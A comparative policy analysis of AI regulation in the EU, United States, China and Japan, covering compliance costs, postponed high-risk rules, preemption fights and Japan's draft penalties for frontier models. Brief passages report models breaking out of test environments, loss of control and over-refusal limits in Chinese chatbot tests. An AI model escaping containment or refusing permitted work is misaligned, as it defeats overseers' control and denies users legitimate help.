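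The complaint about 50 sets of rules is an argument for one national rule, which could be strict or lenient. Trump's order demands one that is both national and lenient, a "minimally burdensome" standard. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress proposals for a national standard. CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* points out that this went a step beyond the White House's earlier strategy papers. *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Crossan, Franco and Serafino, 2026) reports that the proposals cover child safety, free speech and workers' skills, among other subjects, and warn against vague standards and open-ended liability. A precise federal duty to test dangerous models would meet the objections to vagueness and fragmentation, though perhaps not the demand for a minimal burden.

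### Trust as a reason to regulate

Japan's Cabinet Office argued in its first Basic Plan that people will use AI more if they trust it. AI makes mistakes, discriminates, spreads falsehoods and helps criminals, and these risks "understandably cause public anxiety", which makes people reluctant to try it. The Cabinet Office expected use to grow if the government identifies risks promptly and ensures that AI is transparent, fair and safe. That use would produce workplace data with which Japanese developers could build better systems.

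The European Commission reasoned similarly in its 2020 white paper on AI, calling lack of trust a main obstacle to wider use. It concluded that Europe needed binding law, while Japan relied mostly on guidance. In its Action Plan, reproduced by AGORA, the Trump administration also attributes slow adoption in fields such as health care to distrust and a lack of clear standards for managing risk, which are both reasons for the government to do more, as well as to complicated regulation.

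Japan is a good place to test whether distrust holds back adoption, because few people there use AI. In a survey for the communications ministry's 2025 white paper, 26.7% of Japanese respondents had used generative AI, compared with 68.8% of Americans and 81.2% of Chinese. Japanese non-users most often said that they did not need it or did not know how to use it. Companies' most common concern was not knowing how to use it effectively, followed by leaks of internal information and other security risks. Distrust therefore seems to matter more to companies than to individuals, but it is not the main obstacle for either.

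In its first plan, Japan's Cabinet Office mentioned insufficient understanding of AI's effects as well as its risks. In the second, it observed that large companies and research institutions were adopting AI rapidly and called for more use in smaller companies and the regions. Large and small companies operate under the same AI law, so money, skills and staff are more likely than the law to explain the difference in adoption.

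In international surveys, trust in AI is correlated with its use. KPMG and the University of Melbourne surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for a study published in 2025. In emerging economies 57% were willing to trust AI, compared with 39% in advanced economies, and people in emerging economies also used it more. About 70% of all respondents thought that AI needed regulation. But a survey taken at one time cannot show whether trust leads to use or the reverse. People in the most regulated countries also do not stand out as the most trusting.

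The argument that regulation increases adoption by building trust is more convincing for particular uses than for AI as a whole. A hospital may refuse to buy a diagnostic tool without an independent check, so a clear standard could help such tools sell. A student is unlikely to wait for a standard before using a chatbot to draft an essay. This supports the EU's practice of sorting systems by use, but it does not show that every duty in the AI Act increases adoption enough to justify its cost.

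### What the EU's AI Act costs

When it proposed the Act in 2021, the Commission estimated that complying would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth about €170,000, and that verification could cost another €3,000 to €7,500. Together these are 5% to 9% of the system's value. A company without a quality management system would also have to create one, which a study for the Commission estimated would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year to maintain. A start-up may have to pay for this before selling anything, while a large manufacturer may already have such a system.

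The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, forecast a much higher cost of €31 billion over five years. It assumed that the Act would add 17% to the cost of all AI investment. CEPS, the Brussels research institute whose work had produced the 17% figure, replied that the figure applied only to high-risk systems and to companies that did not yet meet any of the requirements. CEPS had the stronger argument, because most AI systems are not high-risk.

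Both sides forecast the Act's costs before legislators added duties for general-purpose models, and the EU has since delayed some of the rules covered by those forecasts. The figures are useful for judging which companies would find compliance hardest, but they don't measure what the Act has cost so far.

Other evidence suggests that regulation is not the main reason Europe lags. Abiri cites the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who blames fragmented capital markets, punitive bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and inflexible labour markets more than digital regulation. Differences within the EU fit this explanation. In 2024, according to the EU's statistical office, 27.6% of Danish businesses with at least ten employees used AI, but only 3.1% of Romanian ones did. Both countries were subject to the same EU data protection law, and the AI Act had barely begun to apply. These shared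 rules cannot explain the ninefold difference, although they may still reduce adoption across the EU.

### Japan's agile governance

Japan's government wants to make the country "the most AI-friendly country in the world", which the law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune takes to mean the easiest place to develop and deploy AI. The government's approach to risk, "responsible agile governance", is based on the observation that AI changes faster than legislation. According to the Cabinet Office, in the seven months between the two Basic Plans, AI agents spread rapidly and the unauthorised use of people's faces and voices drew public attention. If Japan had passed a detailed law in December 2025, it might have been focused on the wrong problems by the following July.

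The Cabinet Office therefore wants to issue guidance, monitor the results and revise the guidance as needed, with responses at three levels. Institutional responses are laws and guidelines that ministries keep under review. Technical responses are controls built into a model's design and tests of whether those controls work. Organisational responses are steps a company or agency takes itself, such as training staff and deciding who is responsible for an AI agent's actions. For example, if an agent wrongly cancelled hospital appointments, technical limits should stop it from cancelling many at once, a named manager should answer for the error, and the ministry should improve its guidance after learning of the case.

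One of the government's own reforms casts doubt on the idea that legislation is too slow. In December 2025 it was still considering changes to the consent rules for using personal data in AI development, and by the following July the changes were law. Businesses may now pass on personal data without consent if the recipient uses it solely for AI development or other work that counts as compiling statistics, and they face penalties if they break the conditions. The Diet can evidently pass a law quickly, penalties included, when the aim is to help developers. A defender of agile governance could reply that a narrow amendment is much easier to write than a general law on AI safety. Officials also still had to draft detailed regulations for the amendment.

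Another weakness of voluntary rules is that the companies most likely to follow them are often those that were already careful. Japan's criminal, privacy and sector laws partly make up for this because they also apply to careless companies. Guidelines can also help a court decide whether a company took reasonable care. But guidelines offer less protection against new dangers that existing laws do not cover, such as a foreign developer's decision to release a model that is unusually good at breaking into computers. Japan has little power over such a developer unless the developer wants to do business there.

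Japan's agile approach to regulation can loosen rules as easily as tighten them. A new team in the Cabinet Secretariat is to work with the government's regulatory reform council to coordinate a review of laws and guidelines that affect the development and use of AI. The Cabinet Office has also promised to keep the AI Act under review because of risks from frontier models. That promise will be easier to judge once Japan has a serious incident or near miss to respond to. Agility is also in tension with the trust argument, because a hospital or bank may hesitate to invest heavily in AI if the guidance could change every few months.

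The strategy also includes what the Cabinet Office calls open "AI sovereignty". Japan should be able to choose and run AI without depending too heavily on any one country or company, while still buying from foreign suppliers and working with partners. This requires "strategic autonomy", the ability to keep critical systems running if a supplier withdraws, and "strategic indispensability", which means making products that others need badly enough to keep trading with Japan. Officials are counting on Japanese semiconductor equipment, materials and robots to be such products. They also favour "vertical AI", systems built for a particular industry with data from its workplaces, and "physical AI", which controls machines such as robots and vehicles.

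GENAI, the government's in-house AI service, is meant to show how this works. Officials can choose among models, and the government plans to use more Japanese ones. It also plans to publish the service's source code so that local authorities can adopt it. Having several suppliers protects Japan if one company fails or raises its prices, but it helps less if all the best models come from one country whose government restricts access. Downloadable models are a better safeguard because nobody can withdraw a copy that Japan already has, although Japan would still need chips and electricity to run it.

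### China's claim that development and security go together

China's 2023 measures on generative AI commit the state to giving equal weight to development and security. The reasoning is that a technologically backward country is insecure, because stronger rivals can cut off its supplies or outmatch its armed forces. Insecurity also hurts development, since a serious accident or public disorder could halt investment. On this view, markets do not reliably address either danger, so the state should direct both investment and regulation, and adjust the balance as conditions change.

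Chinese regulators relaxed their draft measures in 2023. The draft would have required a licence for every service and held developers to a standard of truthfulness they could not realistically meet. According to Abiri, the Cyberspace Administration dropped both requirements from the final version but kept algorithm filings, security assessments and the political content rules. Eleven companies reportedly had approval less than a month after the measures took effect, and 346 services had registered by March 2025. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues that China's leniency may give its companies a short-term advantage over European and American ones.

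The episode supports the claim that a strong state can regulate without halting development. It also shows that officials put political security first, because they gave up a strict demand for accuracy but kept their demand for political conformity. A Chinese official could reply that developers could filter political answers but could not guarantee accurate ones. Giving development and security "equal weight" does not settle which should prevail when they conflict. By Sheehan and Singer's account, development usually prevailed.

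Central direction makes China's balance between promoting and restraining AI harder for outsiders to check. American agencies often publish draft rules and companies' comments on them, but Abiri had to infer the motives for China's changes largely from successive drafts and official speeches. If officials underestimate a danger, independent researchers and journalists have less room to say so. Concentrated power may make leaders slower to recognise a mistake, though it lets the state correct the mistake quickly once they do.

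The economic argument is also uncertain. In a criticism of American policy summarised by ChinaTechNews, the Chinese scholar Jiang Yuhao argues that huge corporate spending on AI has brought few productivity gains outside the technology industry, especially in the United States. This could also apply to China's AI Plus, since a ministry can more easily make factories install AI than make them use it well.

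### Programmes and money

The American Action Plan promotes AI largely by removing obstacles for private companies. Its infrastructure chapter, as CSET summarises it, would speed up permits, open federal land to data centres and power plants, expand the electricity grid and revive chip manufacturing. The plan does not give a total cost for these measures. It also recommends supervised test sites and a "try-first" culture in American industry, much like the Japanese call to "try first".

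Under the EU's AI Continent Action Plan, the Commission hopes to mobilise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for up to five "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training advanced models. Much of the total would come from private investors, and member states would help pay for the gigafactories. The plan also covers data, skills and the use of AI in industry, and offers companies help complying with the AI Act.

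Japan's second plan combines subsidies and tax incentives with a successor to the Fugaku supercomputer. A footnote gives the government's projections for public and private investment by fiscal year 2040. Its English translation is garbled, but the figures appear to be ¥23.1 trillion for vertical AI, ¥10.5 trillion for physical AI and ¥68.0 trillion for semiconductors. Wider use of AI should also raise the growth rate of total factor productivity, roughly how much the economy produces from given labour and capital, by 0.2 percentage points. That gain would be worthwhile, but modest compared with the national renewal described in the rest of the plan.

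China's AI Plus initiative sets targets for the use of AI rather than for spending. The State Council wants penetration of new AI devices and agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, in fields from scientific research to public administration. Local governments and state funds provide much of the money through their own programmes.

| Government | Promotion figure | What it measures | Body that manages risk |
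|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $109 billion in 2024 | Private AI investment; the Action Plan gives no total | AI safety institute, now CAISI: up to $10 million from Congress for 2024 |
| European Union | €200 billion | Target for public and private money combined | AI Office: more than 125 staff in 2025 |
| Japan | ¥101.6 trillion by fiscal 2040 | Projected public and private investment, two-thirds of it in semiconductors | AI Safety Institute: staff to increase, with no number in the plan |
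| China | $9.3 billion in 2024 | Private AI investment; AI Plus gives no total | Cyberspace Administration, which also regulates the rest of the internet |

These figures cannot show which government spends the most because they mix money already invested with targets and projections, and cover periods from one year to well over a decade. The European and Japanese figures combine public and private money, while the American and Chinese ones cover only private investment. The American and Chinese figures are comparable because they come from the same source and year, and they show that American private investment was nearly twelve times as large. That comparison still understates China's spending because it excludes state funding.

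The entries for risk management are not comparable either, because one is a budget, another is a headcount, and the Cyberspace Administration's work goes far beyond AI. A small budget does not prove neglect, because testing a model costs much less than building the data centre that trains it. It matters more whether the testers have enough skilled people and computing power to keep up with new models. Experience with medicines suggests that promoters of AI should care about this too. After Congress let the US Food and Drug Administration charge companies fees, and later modernised its procedures, the median review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9, while the number of approvals rose.

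## Where promotion and risk control have collided

In 2025 and 2026 each of the four governments had to decide whether a particular AI law should give way to its plans for growth. The EU postponed duties it had already enacted. The Trump administration tried to override state laws but could not get Congress to agree. China dropped a general AI law from its legislative plans and later promised to speed one up. Japan moved in the opposite direction, from an AI Act without penalties to a draft bill that would add penalties.

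### The EU postpones its high-risk rules

The AI Act's requirements for most high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission for a two-year pause. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause and no grace period. In September Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister who wrote the EU's 2024 report on competitiveness, also called for a pause in the high-risk rules. On 19 November the Commission changed course and proposed delaying these rules through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a bill to amend the Act.

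The official reason was a lack of technical standards. The Act's requirements are broad. For instance, developers of high-risk systems must use sufficiently representative training data. Standards turn such phrases into tests that engineers can run, and under EU law a company that follows an official standard is presumed to meet the requirement that standard covers. The Commission had asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to finish the standards for the Act by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. Without standards, a small company would have had to guess how much testing was enough, and a regulator might later have disagreed.

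The lack of standards was a real problem, and *EU AI Act Update* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, also lists it among the causes of the delay. But the Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself when standards are late. Lawmakers also used the bill to make changes that pressure from business explains better than missing standards do. They narrowed the definition of a "safety component", so that software which only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts as one. They exempted machinery makers from some duties under the Act, and extended concessions for small businesses to many companies with up to 749 employees.

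The Commission proposed that the high-risk duties begin some months after it confirmed that standards and guidance were ready, with a final deadline in case they never were. Parliament and the Council both preferred fixed dates, which companies can plan around, but their talks in April 2026 failed, partly over how the Act should apply to products that already have their own EU safety rules. Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May, and the two institutions adopted it in June. The amendments were in force by the end of July, days before the original deadline.

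Duties for the high-risk uses in Annex III now start on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned, and those for AI in regulated products on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. For some systems the delay may become a permanent exemption. As Orrick explains, a system already on the market when the Annex III duties begin must meet them only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. An employer could therefore buy a hiring tool in November 2027 and keep using it for years without the protections the Act was meant to give applicants. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if they are not modified.

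The same law made some rules stricter. It bans AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, including "nudifier" apps, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. The bans cover systems designed for the purpose and general ones whose developers failed to take reasonable precautions against such output. The Commission's proposal had not included the bans, but Parliament and the Council added them after Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, generated sexualised images of real people in early 2026. The bans took effect on 2 December 2026, a year before the first of the postponed duties.

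The AI Office also gained power and is now the sole supervisor of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. For these systems it receives reports of serious incidents and can inspect companies remotely or on site. A large American developer therefore deals with one regulator in Brussels instead of up to 27 national ones, which is simpler, but that regulator is more specialised.

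One amendment is hard to classify as either promotion or risk control, because it weakens a privacy protection to make discrimination easier to detect. Companies may now process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias in a wider range of AI systems, if this is strictly necessary and they have first considered using other data.

More than a hundred civil society groups opposed the wider Digital Omnibus package, which also covered data protection, calling it a historic rollback of digital rights. The Commission replied that it was simplifying the rules without lowering protection. On AI, the survival of most high-risk requirements supports that reply. It is less convincing for people harmed by a high-risk system before December 2027, or by an exempt older system after that. The delay also means that companies that prepared for 2026 took on costs that slower competitors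 have avoided.

### The Trump administration against state AI laws

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. When Trump tried to block state AI laws by executive order that December, he therefore had no new statute to rely on.

The White House sent Congress its legislative framework on 20 March 2026. The framework would have Congress override state laws on developers' liability, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026). It would also protect developers from lawsuits and keep the government from intervening in AI content. It would not introduce compulsory licences for training data or create a new federal rule-making agency. The technology industry praised it. Republican leaders promised to work with Democrats, but Bloomberg Government warned that a lack of consensus could cause the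 effort to fail.

The framework's treatment of liability matters because developers who can be sued over faulty models have a financial reason to test them. If Congress removes both the state rules and the lawsuits, other federal bodies have to provide that incentive. The administration prefers to use existing agencies because they know their own fields, as the Food and Drug Administration knows medical devices. But none has general responsibility for a chatbot that helps someone break into a computer network.

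In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, offered more in return for overriding state laws. Their 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act, would freeze state laws for three years and require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). It would also write existing federal AI programmes into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026).

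House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. Labour unions and consumer advocates objected to losing state protections, while a safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The Senate draft of September went further, with a duty of care and a federal power to block unsafe models. Although the three texts have different authors and are not successive offers from the White House, each added more federal control than the one before. This suggests that support for overriding state laws depends on replacing them with something substantial.

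By early December 2026 Congress had not enacted any of them. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal attempt to displace state AI laws since the December 2025 order, and it continued to argue that no president or agency can erase them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The November midterms further weakened the administration's position, since Democrats will hold both chambers of Congress from January, as Smith notes. They could pass a stricter federal standard, but Trump could veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. A stalemate would leave the state laws in place.

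Public concern about AI rose sharply in September 2026. The administration responded quickly with the Super Intelligence Force and the accord between Trump and AI chief executives, but neither imposed a legal duty on developers. Participation was also voluntary under the June order on frontier models, which Trump signed after the White House abandoned an earlier draft in May.

The administration therefore kept federal rules light but did not get the single lenient standard it wanted. State governments still set the main AI-specific duties for American developers, and companies can fairly complain that the order was supposed to end this fragmentation. The administration is partly responsible, because its framework gave opponents little in exchange for giving up state protections.

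### China's general AI law

The State Council included a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then left it out of the 2025 plan without a detailed explanation. The omission fits Sheehan and Singer's view that Beijing was prioritizing development over managing risk. The government gave up little control by leaving the law out, because the Cyberspace Administration could already regulate public chatbots. In October 2025 the national legislature made a smaller change, adding an article to the Cybersecurity Law that supports AI research and calls for better monitoring of AI risks.

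The government publicly raised the law again in 2026. In July Jiang Yi, spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission, the planning agency, promised to speed up work on it, according to *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業*, a report in the Hong Kong business newspaper 信報財經新聞. He also called for closer monitoring of risks and a response to AI's effects on jobs. At the same event he said that AI-related industries were growing by more than 30% and that China's AI computing capacity was 2.8 times its level a year earlier. He cited an estimate of 4 trillion yuan in new direct investment in computing networks between 2026 and 2030, and warned local governments against all rushing to build them at once.

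The agency repeated the promise on 3 November at a news conference where Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of its innovation department, spoke. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) describes the planned legislation as "foundational and comprehensive". According to AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a digest of press reports, the legislation would cover data, computing power and algorithms, and regulate important uses of AI. Officials also plan safety standards for the whole life of an AI system and protection for workers displaced by AI.

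China's rules for generative AI apply mainly to services offered to the public, so they barely cover a model that breaks out of a test environment before its release. TC260, the standards committee, described such incidents in September. A life-cycle standard, which begins at the development stage, could fill this gap by specifying how to isolate a model during training and when to stop a test. It is unclear whether companies would have to follow it, because many Chinese standards are voluntary.

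A general law might not be stricter. The planning agency focuses mainly on investment and growth, and a law on data and computing power could help developers by settling who may use these resources. China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026) reports that officials at the same news conference promised to extend AI Plus across more industries by 2030. They gave no timetable for the law, which the agency cannot pass itself. The planned standards are a better sign than the law of greater concern about safety, especially as the *Qiushi* essay on loss of control appeared in the same month.

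### Japan reconsiders its AI Act

Japan's AI Act requires the government to review how the law is working and take any necessary measures, as the Cabinet Office noted in *人工知能戦略専門調査会における検討状況について* (2025). In the second Basic Plan, adopted on 14 July 2026, about a year after most of the Act took effect, the government promised that ministries would review their systems and operations, "including those under the AI Act". At that point the review could have led to either lighter or stricter rules.

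Japan's government began by looking for obstacles to AI. A new council on AI and digital reform, chaired by Chief Cabinet Secretary Minoru Kihara, first met on 22 October. Its agenda included the AI Act, the legal status of contracts made by AI agents, and work legally reserved for licensed professions, according to *AI・デジタル改革推進会議が初会合 改革原則や実装計画、年末に中間整理* (春夏冬, 2026). The government was also asking companies which regulations hindered them. It planned to examine more than 16,000 laws and other rules by December to make AI easier to use, according to *Japan plant umfassende Gesetzesreformen für den Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz* (Ziegler, 2026).

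A separate working group in the Cabinet Office moved towards stricter rules for the most capable systems. It first met on 28 October, saw a draft on 11 November and received a fuller outline a week later. The most detailed account is *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. Under the outline, providers of AI that could play a central part in a major cyberattack, or in a terrorist attack with weapons such as chemical or biological agents, would have to take safety measures and report serious harm. The government could demand information, recommend changes and then order them, and the AI Safety Institute would get a larger role.

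The penalties are deliberately indirect. If a provider's weak safeguards let criminals use its model to attack Japanese hospitals, the provider would face a penalty for failing to report the harm or disobeying an order to fix the problem, but would not be fined for the weak safeguards themselves. The outline states that it would be inappropriate to regulate the development and use of AI as such, and that the policy of promoting both does not need to change.

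This design suits a field in which nobody yet knows exactly which safeguards are enough, because it gives companies a chance to correct honest mistakes. It also gives officials the information they need to respond. But the threat of punishment comes late, so a careless provider can wait for an order before spending money on safety, and by then the damage may be done.

According to the outline, one reason officials gave for abandoning purely voluntary cooperation was that some companies had refused to cooperate with investigations under Article 16 of Japan's AI Act. The article lets the government study AI developments, investigate cases in which AI has infringed people's rights, and give companies guidance. The outline does not name the companies or specify what information the government wanted, so the refusals may have been serious or trivial. Either way, they are direct evidence of the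 weakness in Japan's approach, which depends on companies' goodwill because the duty to cooperate carries no penalty. The outline also cited growing fears since the start of 2026 about AI misuse and unexpected AI behaviour, as well as the laws already in force in California and the EU.

The working group heard from six companies, which disagreed about how far the law should go. 日本時事新聞 summarises three of the submissions. Anthropic's Japanese arm called voluntary efforts insufficient and supported binding rules for frontier developers, including incident reports and a risk report every six months. It also wanted one evaluation to count in several countries. Google asked the government to avoid duties that apply before a model's release, and to limit incident reports mainly to cases that had caused serious damage in Japan. SB Intuitions, a developer in the SoftBank group, wanted the same rules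 for foreign and Japanese services, so that the burden would not fall only on domestic companies.

The outline reflects several of these requests. It covers foreign services if people in Japan use them to a certain extent, protects trade secrets and is meant to be consistent with foreign laws. Companies that only build someone else's model into a product would probably avoid the heaviest duties. The outline does not set the capability threshold that will determine how many developers the law affects.

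On 27 November, a Japanese government panel presented the outline of a bill to revise the country's AI law. Jiji Press's *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026) reports that the government wants to submit the bill to the Diet soon and that officials apparently had OpenAI and Anthropic in mind. The bill is also meant to address unexpected AI behavior, including loss of control, according to IT之家's *日本拟修改人工智能法* (2026), a Chinese report based on Kyodo News. Four months earlier, the second Basic Plan had left loss of control out of its examples of risk.

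*Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026) mentions fines of up to 100 million yen (about $628,000) for businesses that disobey orders, up to a year in prison for individuals, and on-site inspections. A fine of that size would hardly trouble Google or OpenAI, and the inspections and the embarrassment of publicly defying an order would probably matter more to them. As of early December, the Diet had not voted on a bill and could still change or reject one.

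Japan has so far kept its promise of agile governance better than its critics might have expected. Officials identified a weakness in the law and outlined a remedy within fifteen months of the Act coming fully into force. They were able to keep the aim of making Japan the world's most AI-friendly country because the new duties would apply to only a few powerful systems.

### Are all four moving to lighter rules?

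Some AI measures are stricter and others are lighter, so the EU's delay and Trump's order against state laws do not by themselves show a worldwide retreat from regulation. The table compares both kinds of measure and gives the status of each in early December 2026.

| Government | Lighter rules | Stricter rules |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | High-risk duties postponed by 12 to 16 months (in force) | Bans on "nudifier" systems; wider powers for the AI Office (in force) |
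| United States | Override of state AI laws (draft bills) | Audits, a duty of care and a power to block unsafe models (draft bills) |
| China | General AI law left out of the 2025 plan | General AI law and life-cycle safety standards (promised) |
| Japan | Easier use of personal data for AI development (enacted); review of 16,000 rules (planned) | Safety duties, reporting and penalties for advanced AI (outline of a bill) |

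Governments appear to be easing the rules for everyday uses of AI while adding controls on the most capable models. The entries fit this pattern better than a general retreat, which would leave the right-hand column nearly empty. Japan has separated the two sets of rules most clearly, since it is reviewing thousands of ordinary regulations while drafting penalties for a few large developers. The EU postponed duties for hiring tools but kept those for general-purpose models. American lawmakers who want to freeze state laws have also proposed audits of four named companies.

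The pattern has exceptions. The EU's new bans apply to cheap image tools as well as powerful models, and China's content rules apply to any chatbot that can influence public opinion. The Trump administration's own framework also fits the pattern poorly, because it proposed lighter treatment of developers in general. The new federal duties came from members of Congress.

The evidence for a move to lighter rules is stronger if only enacted measures count. The EU's delay and Japan's data amendment are law, whereas most of the stricter rules in the table are drafts or promises. Part of the reason may be that companies know which existing duties they want to escape, while the people a future rule would protect do not know that it would protect them. Timing also matters, because the EU and Japan began the loosening measures in 2025, before models such as Claude Mythos had raised fears of AI-assisted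 attacks. Japan's penalties and the American drafts came afterwards and have had only months to become law.

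## What the law requires of AI developers

A company that releases a powerful model must do the most to comply with the law in the EU and China, and the least in Japan. In the United States, its duties vary by state, and under California's and New York's frontier laws they depend on how much computing power the company used to train the model.

Suppose that in December 2026 a large American company releases a chatbot that writes text and makes images. It runs on a new model that the company trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, which is five times the level at which EU law presumes systemic risk and half the level at which California's frontier law begins to apply. In practice, OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their chatbots in mainland China, but a Chinese company would have the same main duties under Chinese law.

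### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act sorts AI systems into four tiers by use. It bans a few practices, such as scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unfair treatment. High-risk systems will need risk management, documentation and human oversight once the postponed rules take effect. Systems that talk to people or generate content must disclose that they are AI. The Act adds almost no requirements for other systems, such as spam filters.

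General-purpose models do not fit these tiers because they have no single use. The Act gives their developers separate duties, which began in August 2025. The company in the example has to:

1. notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will
2. appoint a representative in the EU, because it has its headquarters elsewhere
3. write technical documentation for the AI Office and tell customers what they need to know to build on the model
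4. adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training content
5. evaluate the model for systemic risks, including through simulated attacks, and reduce those risks
6. protect the model against theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office

Developers plan how much compute they will use in advance, so the deadline for the notice can fall long before release. A developer may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite the amount of compute used, but it must meet the extra duties unless the European Commission agrees. If the model is below the compute threshold, the developer normally needs neither the notice nor the risk evaluation.

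The Act describes these duties only briefly. The code of practice of July 2025 turns them into procedures, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A company that signs the safety and security chapter agrees to write a framework for judging and limiting systemic risks, and to send the AI Office a report on each new model, normally by the time of release. It also agrees to bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed or no qualified evaluator is available. The company must send a first report within two days if the model contributes to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and within five days if it contributes to a serious cybersecurity breach.

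Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code went further than the Act, and no large Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories in August 2025. The code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show the AI Office by other means that they comply with the Act.

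The Commission could not enforce the duties on general-purpose models for the first year (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models, order companies to reduce risks and impose fines, according to the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026). Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

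The maximum fine for these developers is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. They can be fined just for refusing a request for information (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Banned practices carry higher fines, of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover.

The Commission can also remove a model from the market. In September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A developer with many European customers could lose more from a withdrawal than from a fine.

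The company must also inform people that they are talking to an AI and put machine-readable marks on its chatbot's output. These rules took effect in August 2026. Developers of older systems had until 2 December to add the marks, but a new chatbot needs them from launch. More than 180 organisations, including OpenAI, have signed a separate code on marking AI content, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai's *欧盟AI监管进入"实质执法"阶段* (2026).

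The AI Office would supervise both the model and the chatbot, because the same company made them. If an employer in Germany turned the model into a hiring tool, a German authority would generally be responsible for the tool. The EU is better equipped to police a few large developers than the many businesses that use their models, because national authorities are less prepared than the AI Office. Yicai reports that by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission their contact point for market surveillance, although the deadline was August 2025.

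### China's filing and labelling rules

In China, a company needs official clearance before it can launch a public generative AI service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. The 2023 measures on generative AI require a security assessment and an algorithm filing for these services. Regulators interpret the category broadly enough to include general chatbots.

In China, a company seeking clearance for a chatbot applies through the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration. It submits its own security assessment, its rules for annotating training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. Officials can then try the chatbot themselves. The algorithm filing is a separate, simpler form in which the company describes what its algorithm does and how it has assessed the risks. Businesses that build an app on an approved model usually need only a lighter registration.

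TC260's 2024 requirements for generative AI services also set numerical tests. Staff check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data, of which at least 96% must be acceptable. They also put at least 1,000 questions to the chatbot, and at least 90% of its answers must pass. The chatbot must refuse at least 95% of the questions on a list it should not answer, and no more than 5% of those on a list it should answer. The 5% limit stops a developer from passing with a chatbot that refuses to discuss China at all. The document is formally guidance, but a company that ignored it would have little chance of clearance.

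These rules do not depend on training compute. A small model that answers the public's questions about politics needs clearance, but a far more powerful model used only in a company's own laboratory does not. This distinction makes sense only if the main danger is what the public reads.

China also has labelling rules, which took effect on 1 September 2025. Providers must put a visible label on AI-made images and other content that could mislead people, and a hidden label in the file's metadata that identifies the provider. Social media platforms must check the metadata and warn users about content that is, or appears to be, AI-made. Users may ask for a copy without the visible label if they accept responsibility for labelling it, and the provider must then keep a record for at least six months. EU law also requires hidden marks, but places no equivalent duty on platforms to check for them.

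China's amended Cybersecurity Law has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its new article on AI gives developers no specific duties. Other amendments matter more to companies because they raise the maximum fine for the most serious violations to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million), which is still small by EU standards. Regulators can impose a stronger sanction by refusing clearance or suspending a service, which immediately cuts the company off from its Chinese users.

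Chinese regulators have also begun to address emotional dependence on AI. In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules that would require providers of human-like companion services to remind users to take breaks and to bring in a person when a user threatens suicide. These duties could also apply to providers of general chatbots that people come to treat as friends.

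### Japan's duty to cooperate

In Japan, a developer can release an AI model without filing anything or passing an official test. The country's AI Act gives developers a duty to cooperate with government measures, according to the official outline on the Japanese Law Translation website, but the Act has no fines.

Officials would rely mainly on Article 16 inquiries. For example, if the company's chatbot began producing fake nude images of schoolchildren, the Cabinet Office could ask how the safeguards worked, study the harm and advise the company to fix the safeguards. The Act sets no penalty for declining, although the proposed revision would change this for the most dangerous systems.

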